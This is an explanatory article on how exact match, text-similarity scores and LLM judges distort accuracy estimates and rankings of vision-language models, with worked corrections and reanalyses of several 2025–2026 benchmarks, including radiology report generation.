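Exact match underestimated every system's accuracy by 15 to 43 points, and the judges overestimated it by 5 to 22. Because the overestimate varied between systems, the judges also distorted the gaps between them. With the list of verbs, people rated GPT-4o mini 9 points more accurate than Llama-3.2-11B. Exact match showed no gap, and the two judges put GPT-4o mini ahead by 23 and 26 points.

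The judges ranked the systems in mostly the same order as humans did. Over four runs, the Kendall correlation between the GPT-4o judge's ranking and the human ranking ranged from 0.76 to 0.98, compared with 0.69 for exact match. But two runs with the same prompt gave 0.91 and 0.76, so a single run may not be representative.

In pairwise comparison, the order and length of the answers can influence the judge's verdict. When Laskar and colleagues swapped the two answers, judges changed their choice in 36% to 79% of cases, depending on the judge. Length bias, measured as the extent to which wrong choices were associated with answer length, ranged from 21.5% to 76.4%.

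LLaVA-Critic-7B had the highest length bias of the judges and was also the most accurate, agreeing with larger judges on 77% to 80% of comparisons. But accuracy here meant agreement with the verdicts of GPT-4o and LLaVA-Critic-70B rather than those of people, so a small judge could score well by sharing the larger judges' biases. LLaVA-Critic-70B is also a larger version of LLaVA-Critic-7B.

Running every comparison in both orders, as Khan and colleagues did, can expose position bias. Judging each answer separately avoids that bias, but the judge may still prefer longer or more detailed answers.

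### Correcting a score for known errors

A judge's average score can be corrected if its error rates are known. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) applies a formula that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978 for estimating how common a disease is from an imperfect test. The formula requires the judge's sensitivity, $q_1$, which is the share of right answers it accepts, and its specificity, $q_0$, which is the share of wrong answers it rejects.

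If $\theta$ is the model's true accuracy, the judge accepts a share $q_1$ of the right answers and $1-q_0$ of the wrong ones. As *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) sets out, the expected share of accepted answers is

$$p = q_1\theta + (1-q_0)(1-\theta).$$

Solving for the true accuracy gives

$$\theta = \frac{p + q_0 - 1}{q_0 + q_1 - 1}.$$

If a judge with a sensitivity of 0.95 and a specificity of 0.90 accepts 30% of a model's answers, the corrected accuracy is $(0.30 + 0.90 - 1)/0.85$, or 23.5%. The table shows the corrected accuracy for other scores.

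| Share accepted by the judge | Corrected accuracy |
|---|---|
| 30% | 23.5% |
| 50% | 47.1% |
| 70% | 70.6% |
| 90% | 94.1% |

The raw score is too high for weak models because they give many wrong answers that the judge can accept by mistake. It is too low for strong models because most of the judge's mistakes are rejections of right answers. The two kinds of error cancel out at a score of 66.7%. This judge also shrinks every gap between models to 85% of its true size, but it still ranks the models correctly on average if both error rates are the same for every model.

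The judge's error rates must be estimated from a sample of answers that people have marked, which adds uncertainty. Suppose the judge accepts 30% of 1,000 answers, and people have marked a separate sample of 100 right answers and 100 wrong ones. Lee and colleagues' variance formula then gives a corrected accuracy of 23.5%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 6.4 points either side. If the error rates were known exactly, the margin would be 3.3 points.

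The sample doesn't need the same share of right answers as the benchmark, because the formula uses the two rates separately. Researchers can therefore mark more of whichever kind of answer reduces the uncertainty most. In this example, 50 right answers and 150 wrong ones would narrow the interval to about 5.7 points on either side.

The correction works badly for weak judges. When sensitivity and specificity are both 0.60, the denominator is 0.2, so a one-point error in the raw score becomes a five-point error in the corrected score. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) also warns that the corrected score becomes unstable in such cases.

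### Why one pair of error rates is not enough

A judge's error rates on one model's answers may not apply to another's. Suppose two models are both right half the time, and the judge accepts 95% of each model's correct answers. The first model's wrong answers are short and obvious, and the judge rejects 95% of them. The second model's wrong answers are detailed and plausible, and the judge rejects only 80%. Their raw scores are then 50% and 57.5%, so the second model appears to lead by 7.5 points.

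Correcting both scores with the average specificity of 0.875 gives 45.5% and 54.5%, which widens the false lead to 9 points. Both scores would return to 50% only if each were corrected with the judge's error rates for that model.

Yao and colleagues found such differences in practice, with the same judge overstating one system's score by 5 points and another's by 19. A judge's accuracy also depends on the type of answer. It may compare names well but miss a wrong colour or position in a long description, so its error rates on a benchmark of names are weak evidence of how well it judges captions.

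Researchers often have to assume that a judge's accuracy rates on one sample also hold for other data. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) used a judge to decide whether comments from two reviewers of a scientific paper were similar. In a sample built around AI-written reviews, the judge recognised 61 of 70 similar pairs and 91 of 94 dissimilar ones. The researchers assumed the same rates held for pairs of human comments, which the sample didn't include, and described this assumption as plausible but untested.

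A more direct method is to have people mark a random sample of each model's answers. In its simplest form, the estimate is

$$\text{accuracy} = \text{human rate on the sample} + (\text{judge's rate on all answers} - \text{judge's rate on the sample}).$$

For example, if people accept 58% of 200 sampled answers, and the judge accepts 64% of the same answers and 66% of all 5,000, the estimated accuracy is 66% minus the 6-point difference on the sample, or 60%. If the judge and the raters disagree on 8% of the sample, the 95% confidence interval is about ±4 points, compared with ±7 points for the human marks alone. The judge therefore reduces the amount of human marking needed, but each new model requires a new sample.

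### Changing models, cost and self-preference

A company can update or withdraw a commercial judge, after which new scores may not be comparable with old ones. Asano and colleagues acknowledge that differences between versions limit exact replication of their results. An open-weight judge such as Qwen2.5-14B avoids this problem because anyone can keep the same weights, prompt and settings. However, its weaknesses will also stay the same, and developers could learn to exploit them by training models to raise its scores.

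Cost is now a weaker objection to language-model judges. CapArena's automated test is cheap, and Laskar and colleagues ran all their small judges on a single GPU. Running judges locally also lets organisations keep private charts and documents on their own machines. But Yao and colleagues point out that the cost recurs with every new system, prompt and training checkpoint. They instead prepare groups of acceptable verbs for each image once and reuse them. For most systems, this gave accuracies closer to the human figures than the judges did, although it still understated some systems' accuracy by up to 17 points.

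Self-preference, a judge's tendency to favour answers from its own model family, is harder to rule out. In Yao and colleagues' study, the two GPT judges overstated GPT-4o mini's score by 16 to 22 points, more than they did for any other system. Asano and colleagues checked for self-preference by scoring the same answers with a Gemini judge and a GPT-4o judge. The two sets of ratings had a Spearman correlation of 0.845, and they concluded that self-preference was limited.

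Their averages are less reassuring. The table shows them for a week of data, on a scale from 1 to 5. OpenAI makes both o3-mini and GPT-4o.

| Model | Faithfulness, Gemini judge | Faithfulness, GPT-4o judge | Informativeness, Gemini judge | Informativeness, GPT-4o judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 | 3.09 | 2.69 | 3.22 | 2.48 |
| Gemini 1.5 | 2.81 | 2.58 | 2.91 | 2.38 |
| o3-mini | 2.74 | 2.70 | 2.81 | 2.46 |

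With the Gemini judge, Gemini 2.0 leads o3-mini by 0.35 points on faithfulness and 0.41 on informativeness. With the GPT-4o judge, both leads nearly disappear, and o3-mini moves ahead of Gemini 1.5. Self-preference by either judge could explain this pattern, as could a difference in their standards. The comparison shows that the result depends on the choice of judge, but human ratings are needed to determine which judge is more accurate.

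A judge from a model family that isn't being tested would avoid the problem of leniency toward its own family, but such a judge is not always easy to find. VISTAQA's judge is a Qwen model, and two of the systems it scores are built on Qwen3-VL. The published κ of 0.84 pools all models' answers, so it doesn't show whether the judge was more lenient with those two.

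## How the choice of score changes conclusions about models

Suppose that every reference in a benchmark is a single word. Model A answers in one word and is right 60% of the time. Model B answers in seven-word sentences and is right 80% of the time, and each of its right answers contains the reference. If wrong answers share no words with the reference, each right answer from A gets a Token-F1 of 1 and each right answer from B gets 2/(7 + 1), or 0.25. The averages are

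$$\text{A: } 0.60 \times 1 = 0.60, \qquad \text{B: } 0.80 \times 0.25 = 0.20.$$

Model B is more accurate than model A, but its Token-F1 score is only a third of A's. Even if B answered every question correctly, it would score only 0.25. If it instead shortened its sentences to three words, its score would double to 0.40 with the same number of correct answers. Exact match would widen the gap, to 0.60 for A and 0 for B, while recall would rank the models correctly, with 0.60 for A and 0.80 for B.

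The general cause is easy to see if the average is split into two parts. If $a$ is a model's accuracy, $s_{\text{right}}$ the average score of its right answers and $s_{\text{wrong}}$ that of its wrong ones, then

$$\text{average score} = a \, s_{\text{right}} + (1-a)\, s_{\text{wrong}}.$$

Average scores are guaranteed to rank models by accuracy only if $s_{\text{right}}$ and $s_{\text{wrong}}$ are the same for every model. With text-similarity scores, both depend on length and wording. A model trained on the benchmark's own training questions learns to write like the annotators, which raises $s_{\text{right}}$, and training it to maximize a score such as CIDEr raises it further. A general-purpose assistant that explains its answers is at a disadvantage. Conversely, $s_{\text{wrong}}$ is high when wrong answers closely resemble the references.

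### A published reversal

*MedGEN-Bench* (Yang, Yan and colleagues, 2025) reports several scores for the same seven models on 1,100 questions about medical images. One score comes from a judge, the medical vision-language model Lingshu-32B, which sees the image and the reference and rates each answer from 1 to 5. Another, PubMedBERTScore, is BERTScore with an encoder trained on medical texts.

| Model | Judge | Exact match | PubMedBERTScore | BLEU |
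|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 4.04 | 43.28 | 87.67 | 2.21 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 4.00 | 18.10 | 87.77 | 2.22 |
| GPT-4o | 3.70 | 24.67 | 87.36 | 2.25 |
| HuatuoGPT-Vision | 3.61 | 28.37 | 87.86 | 3.79 |
| Ming-UniVision | 2.82 | 25.68 | 87.08 | 1.62 |
| RadFM | 1.89 | 13.33 | 86.12 | 1.13 |
| Show-o | 1.59 | 3.01 | 74.91 | 0.05 |

Ming-UniVision scores 7.6 points higher than Gemini 2.5 Pro on exact match, but Gemini scores 1.18 points higher on the judge's five-point scale. Exact match and the judge order 5 of the 21 pairs of models differently, and all five pairs include Gemini or GPT-4o.

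The two scores cover different questions, which is part of the explanation. Exact match is meant only for the 300 multiple-choice and 300 fill-in-the-blank questions, while the judge also rates free-text answers and reports. Gemini could be weak on the first two types and strong on the other two.

Answer format probably matters too. The judge rates Qwen3-VL and Gemini almost equally, but Gemini's exact-match score is 25 points lower. Closed questions make up more than half of the total, so if Gemini had really got that many more of them wrong, its average judge score should be lower too. A simpler explanation is that Gemini often wrote more than the short answer that exact match requires. Yang and colleagues don't publish answer lengths, so this is a guess.

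Gemini scores higher than Ming-UniVision on both PubMedBERTScore and the judge's ratings, but the PubMedBERTScore gap is only 0.7 points. Six of the seven models are within 1.8 points of each other on PubMedBERTScore, although the judge's ratings for those six range from 1.89 to 4.04. Raw BERTScores usually fall in a narrow range like this.

The judge's ranking is also uncertain. Yang and colleagues had three clinicians rate 1,000 cases. Their ratings had a Spearman correlation of 0.61 with the judge's overall ratings and differed from them by 0.95 points on average. The cases include image-editing tasks, and the published figures aren't broken down by model, so the judge may still overrate fluent models such as Gemini. Human marks on a sample of both models' answers would settle which one is more accurate.

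### Repeated reports in radiology

A radiology report can score well even when it leaves out a disease. Many scans are mostly normal, and radiologists describe normal findings in standard phrases, so a report that calls everything normal shares many words with the reference.

Parikh, Feragen and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring What VLMs Don't Say*, trained Qwen3-VL-8B on 60,000 examples from ReXGradient, a dataset of chest X-rays with clinicians' reports. They then tested it on 2,000 X-rays, changing only the method for choosing words. Greedy decoding always takes the most likely next word, and beam search keeps track of the four most likely partial reports. The other methods draw words at random according to the model's probabilities, and a higher temperature makes unlikely words more likely to be drawn. RaTEScore is designed to reflect clinical content.

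| Method | Distinct reports | BERTScore | ROUGE-L | RaTEScore |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 0.3% | 0.78 | 0.29 | 0.55 |
| Beam search | 0.5% | 0.78 | 0.30 | 0.55 |
| Random, temperature 0.3 | 36.3% | 0.76 | 0.26 | 0.54 |
| Random, temperature 0.7 | 97.1% | 0.73 | 0.19 | 0.48 |
| Random, 50 most likely words | 100% | 0.71 | 0.14 | 0.44 |
| Random, top 90% of probability | 100% | 0.69 | 0.15 | 0.44 |

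The highest scores went to the methods that wrote almost the same report for every patient. They produced about ten distinct texts for 2,000 X-rays (0.5%), whereas 82% of the human reports were distinct. Greedy decoding and beam search used only 22 to 38 different terms, about 5% of the vocabulary in the human reports. Words strongly associated with one sex in the human reports, such as "mastectomy", lost that association in the generated ones.

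These results show that a model can get the best BERTScore in the comparison while hardly adapting its report to the patient. But the more varied reports may not have been more accurate, since RaTEScore also fell as variety increased and no clinician checked the reports. Random word choice can introduce false findings, and Parikh and colleagues found that it created associations that the human reports didn't have. At a low temperature, for example, the model strongly linked pneumothorax (a collapsed lung) to men.

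With a second model, LLaVA-Rad, random word choice raised the share of distinct reports on ReXGradient from 45.7% to 91.1%, but the text-similarity scores changed by no more than 2%.

A fixed text can even score higher than a model on text similarity. *RadMatch* (2026) compares reports finding by finding and includes a baseline that gives the same standard "normal" report for every scan. On 362 chest CT scans from the CTRG-Chest dataset, this baseline had a ROUGE-L of 0.518 but identified none of the findings. CT-CHAT, a model that takes the scan as input, had a ROUGE-L of only 0.164 but identified 5.3% of them.

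CT-CHAT also reported findings that weren't there, and it did slightly worse than the fixed text on RadMatch's overall measure of error (2.63 against 2.39, where lower is better). ROUGE-L's ranking of the two may therefore be defensible. But the large gap between their ROUGE-L scores makes the fixed text look like a good report, even though it would miss every disease.

*Generating Reports or Repeating Templates?* (2026) found that CT-CHAT wrote the same report for 452 of 1,564 scans (28.9%), while the most common human-written report appeared 13 times (0.8%).

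### Model size in CHIRP

In *CHIRP*, Roger, Humane and colleagues (2025) argue that standard benchmarks miss differences in quality that people notice. They built 20 vision-language models by combining five sizes of the language model Pythia, from 410 million to 12 billion parameters, with four sizes of the CLIP image encoder. They tested them on existing benchmarks, including VQAv2, GQA and TextVQA, and on CHIRP, a new set of 104 open-ended questions. For CHIRP, people or a judge model choose the better of two answers.

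Roger and colleagues saw no clear relationship between image encoder size and scores on existing benchmarks, but human ratings on CHIRP rose with every increase in encoder size. The detailed results only partly support the conclusion that the usual scores hid a real difference. People compared encoder sizes using the four models with the largest language model, and the table shows how those models did on three of the benchmarks.

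| Image encoder | VQAv2 | GQA | TextVQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 51.8% | 34.8% | 28.3% |
| Large | 57.4% | 42.5% | 32.6% |
| Huge | 59.2% | 43.6% | 31.3% |
| Gigantic | 63.0% | 47.7% | 33.2% |

For these models, VQAv2 and GQA rank the encoders in the same order as the human ratings, and the gap between the smallest and largest encoders is 11 to 13 points. The relationship disappears when the smaller language models are included. Averaged over all five language models, VQAv2 accuracy is 50.7%, 53.7%, 52.3% and 53.1% from the smallest encoder to the largest.

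The size of the language model also had a large effect on some scores. With the largest encoder, VQAv2 accuracy rose from 39.1% with the smallest language model to 63.0% with the largest. Roger and colleagues describe only a slight trend, but they average over all the benchmarks, and some of those results are erratic. One model with 6.9 billion parameters got 6.0% on the text questions in ScienceQA, a multiple-choice benchmark, while the smallest model with the same encoder got 38.3%. A score so far below guessing suggests that the larger model's answers weren't in the expected format.

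The human preferences were also weaker than the ratings suggest. People chose the model with the larger encoder in 61.3% of comparisons and the one with the larger language model in 68.5%. Many of CHIRP's questions ask for creative or emotional interpretation and have no single right answer, so these votes reflect how much people liked the answers as well as how accurate they were. CHIRP therefore gives stronger evidence that averaging several benchmarks can hide a trend than that string-based scoring rules missed one.

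### Cases where the choice mattered less

Changing the score doesn't always change the ranking, as Ye and colleagues showed when they corrected the official string rules. Papers on two recent benchmarks report that their conclusions hold under different text scores.

*CARTBENCH* (2026) tests models on Chinese art. In one of its tasks, ten models write expert-style descriptions of 86 artworks, and a combined score measures how similar these are to descriptions by specialists. BERTScore makes up 45% of this score, a variant of CIDEr 25%, ROUGE-L 20% and BLEU-4 10%. The table shows four of the models.

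| Model | BERTScore | CIDEr variant | ROUGE-L | BLEU-4 | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 0.329 | 0.205 | 0.237 | 0.146 | 0.261 |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 0.319 | 0.223 | 0.223 | 0.138 | 0.258 |
| Qwen3-VL-30B | 0.322 | 0.224 | 0.222 | 0.112 | 0.256 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.201 | 0.160 | 0.160 | 0.069 | 0.170 |

Any choice of weights is somewhat arbitrary, so the researchers tried many others, including 8,000 random sets in one test. In that test, the median Spearman correlation with the original ranking was 0.964. The paper also reports that the top model never changed.

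Its own figures contradict this last claim. The human descriptions ranked first under all 8,000 sets of weights, so a model that always beat the other models would have an average rank of exactly 2. Qwen2.5-VL-72B averaged 2.40 and fell out of the top three in 14% of cases. If the CIDEr variant counts for 40% and the other three scores for 20% each, Qwen3-VL-235B beats Qwen2.5-VL-72B by 0.2252 to 0.2244. The check probably counted the human descriptions as the top "model", since the published correlations fit a list of eleven entries rather than ten.

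The broader ranking is still stable, and expert ratings support part of it. Three art specialists rated the descriptions by Qwen2.5-VL-72B, Qwen3-VL-235B and Gemini 2.5 Flash from 1 to 5 on their use of visible evidence, cultural accuracy and depth. The two Qwen models scored 3.6 to 3.7 on each criterion, and Gemini scored 3.2 to 3.3.

The experts found smaller differences in factual reliability. They reported major errors in 9.3% of Gemini's descriptions, 8.1% of Qwen2.5-VL-72B's and 5.0% of Qwen3-VL-235B's. Gemini's combined score was 35% lower than Qwen2.5-VL-72B's, although their error rates were similar. Format may explain part of the gap in scores, because only 26% of Gemini's descriptions had all four required headings, compared with 100% for the Qwen models.

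The second case is *LongVQUBench* (Nema, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark about the visual quality of long videos. Models must notice faults such as blur or flicker and explain how they affect the viewer. GPT-5 judged the free-text answers for relevance and completeness, and Nema and colleagues also calculated BERTScore for three of the 14 systems.

| System | BERTScore | Judge, relevance | Judge, completeness | Multiple-choice accuracy |
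|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.594 | 88.9% | 45.8% | 69.5% |
| DeepVideoDiscovery | 0.536 | 81.3% | 40.7% | 66.0% |
| Long-RL | 0.505 | 78.3% | 38.7% | 59.9% |

All four measures rank the three systems in the same order. The agreement with multiple-choice accuracy is the most useful, because multiple-choice accuracy doesn't depend on similar wording or a judge's opinion. However, a random ranking of three systems would match any given order one time in six. In addition, GPT-5 judged its own answers, and no human rated the free-text answers.

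Three systems with clear gaps between them are also easy to rank. Across all 14 systems, the judge's scores and multiple-choice accuracy sometimes give different rankings. VideoExplorer scored higher than VQA², a video-quality model, on completeness (38.7% against 37.2%), but VQA² was more accurate on the multiple-choice questions (54.2% against 47.5%).

The prompt may have helped BERTScore here. Nema and colleagues asked every system for a descriptive answer of at most 80 words, so answers probably differed less in length than if one model had answered in one word and another had written a paragraph.

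### Agreement between related scores

It is tempting to treat agreement between several text scores as evidence that a ranking is right. This is only justified if the scores have different weaknesses. Suppose that a model's average on score number $k$ is

$$s_k = a + b + e_k,$$

where $a$ is its accuracy, $b$ is an advantage from writing like the references, and $e_k$ is an error specific to that score. Averaging many scores makes the specific errors cancel out, but $b$ remains in full. If two models differ more in $b$ than in $a$, every score can agree on the wrong order.

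ROUGE-L and BLEU-1 would also rank Model A's short answers above Model B's sentences, because both penalise B's extra words. In the tests by Parikh and colleagues, BERTScore and ROUGE-L both favoured the repeated reports. A second score's agreement doesn't make either result more convincing. The weight test in CARTBENCH has the same limitation. It shows that the ranking doesn't depend much on how four related scores are combined, but all four compare the text with the same references.

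Agreement with a different kind of measure is stronger evidence. Human marks are the most direct, and multiple-choice accuracy can help if it tests the same ability. In CARTBENCH, GLM-4.5V's descriptions had a higher combined score than GPT-5 mini's (0.245 against 0.224), but GLM-4.5V answered 57% of the benchmark's closed questions correctly, compared with 79% for GPT-5 mini. A good score for descriptions therefore can't stand in for accuracy on questions, though this doesn't prove the text scores wrong, because the two tasks require different skills.

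A score that matches human judgments of single answers fairly well can still rank models badly if it favours a particular style, as METEOR did in CapArena.

### Reporting results

*CTest-Metric* (2026), a framework for testing scores on CT reports, requires a clinical score to be insensitive to writing style but sensitive to small, critical factual errors. Common text scores don't reliably meet either requirement, so researchers need to take precautions when using them to compare models.

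One option is to fix the answer format. Every model should get the same instruction about length, and the paper should report the prompt, the average answer length and the decoding method (how the model chooses each word). In tests by Parikh and colleagues, changing the decoding method alone changed one model's BERTScore by 0.09. A fixed format makes the comparison fairer, but it also affects what the benchmark measures. When Roger and colleagues let their models answer 100 GQA questions at length, the larger models' overall accuracy stayed about the same as with short answers, but they often got different questions right.

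Baselines that ignore the image can reveal when a score rewards standard phrases. *Radiological Report Generation as Grounded Set Prediction* (2026) includes three: a fixed normal report, the most common report in the training data, and a random report. If a model barely beats these, its score is poor evidence that it can interpret scans. The share of distinct outputs is also easy to calculate and would have exposed the repeated reports.

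The same paper calculates confidence intervals with a paired bootstrap. A program draws a random set of test items, allowing repeats, scores both models on that set and records the difference. After thousands of repetitions, the middle 95% of the differences form the interval. The program uses the same items for both models because some items are hard for any model.

Suppose two models answer 1,000 questions. Both are right on 740, only the first is right on 60, and only the second is right on 30, so their accuracies are 80% and 77%. The paired interval for the difference is about 3 ± 1.9 points, which excludes zero, while an interval that treats the two results as independent is about 3 ± 3.6 points, which includes zero.

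If several questions are about the same image, confidence intervals should be computed by resampling whole images, because a model that misreads an image may get every question about it wrong. CARTBENCH does this for its 14,421 closed questions about 1,589 artworks. Qwen3-VL-235B led GPT-5 mini by about 4.5 points, with a 95% interval of 3.8 to 5.1.

A confidence interval only accounts for chance in which questions are in the test. On 1,000 questions, Model A's lead over Model B in Token-F1 would be about 40 ± 3 points, and a larger test would make the wrong conclusion look more certain. This is another reason for people to mark a random sample of each model's answers, including those the score accepted.

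Researchers can also use the sample to check the references. Roger and colleagues found 9 wrong reference answers in a sample of 100 GQA questions, which gives a 95% interval of 3.4% to 14.6% for the error rate in the whole dataset. They conclude that two models within three points of each other on GQA could be equally good. But a gap can still be meaningful, since the reference errors affect both models.

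Finally, researchers should use a score only on the kind of text it has been tested on. Yang and colleagues left RadGraph-F1, GREEN and RadCliQ out of their results because these radiology scores were developed and validated on chest X-ray reports, while MedGEN-Bench covers six types of medical image and includes questions that don't call for a report. They also use exact match only for questions with a fixed answer.

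They are less strict with BLEU and PubMedBERTScore, which they report as supplementary measures for free text without a comparable check against clinicians. If applied consistently, the rule would also affect general benchmarks. For example, tests on ten-word captions wouldn't justify using CIDEr to compare models that write a hundred words.
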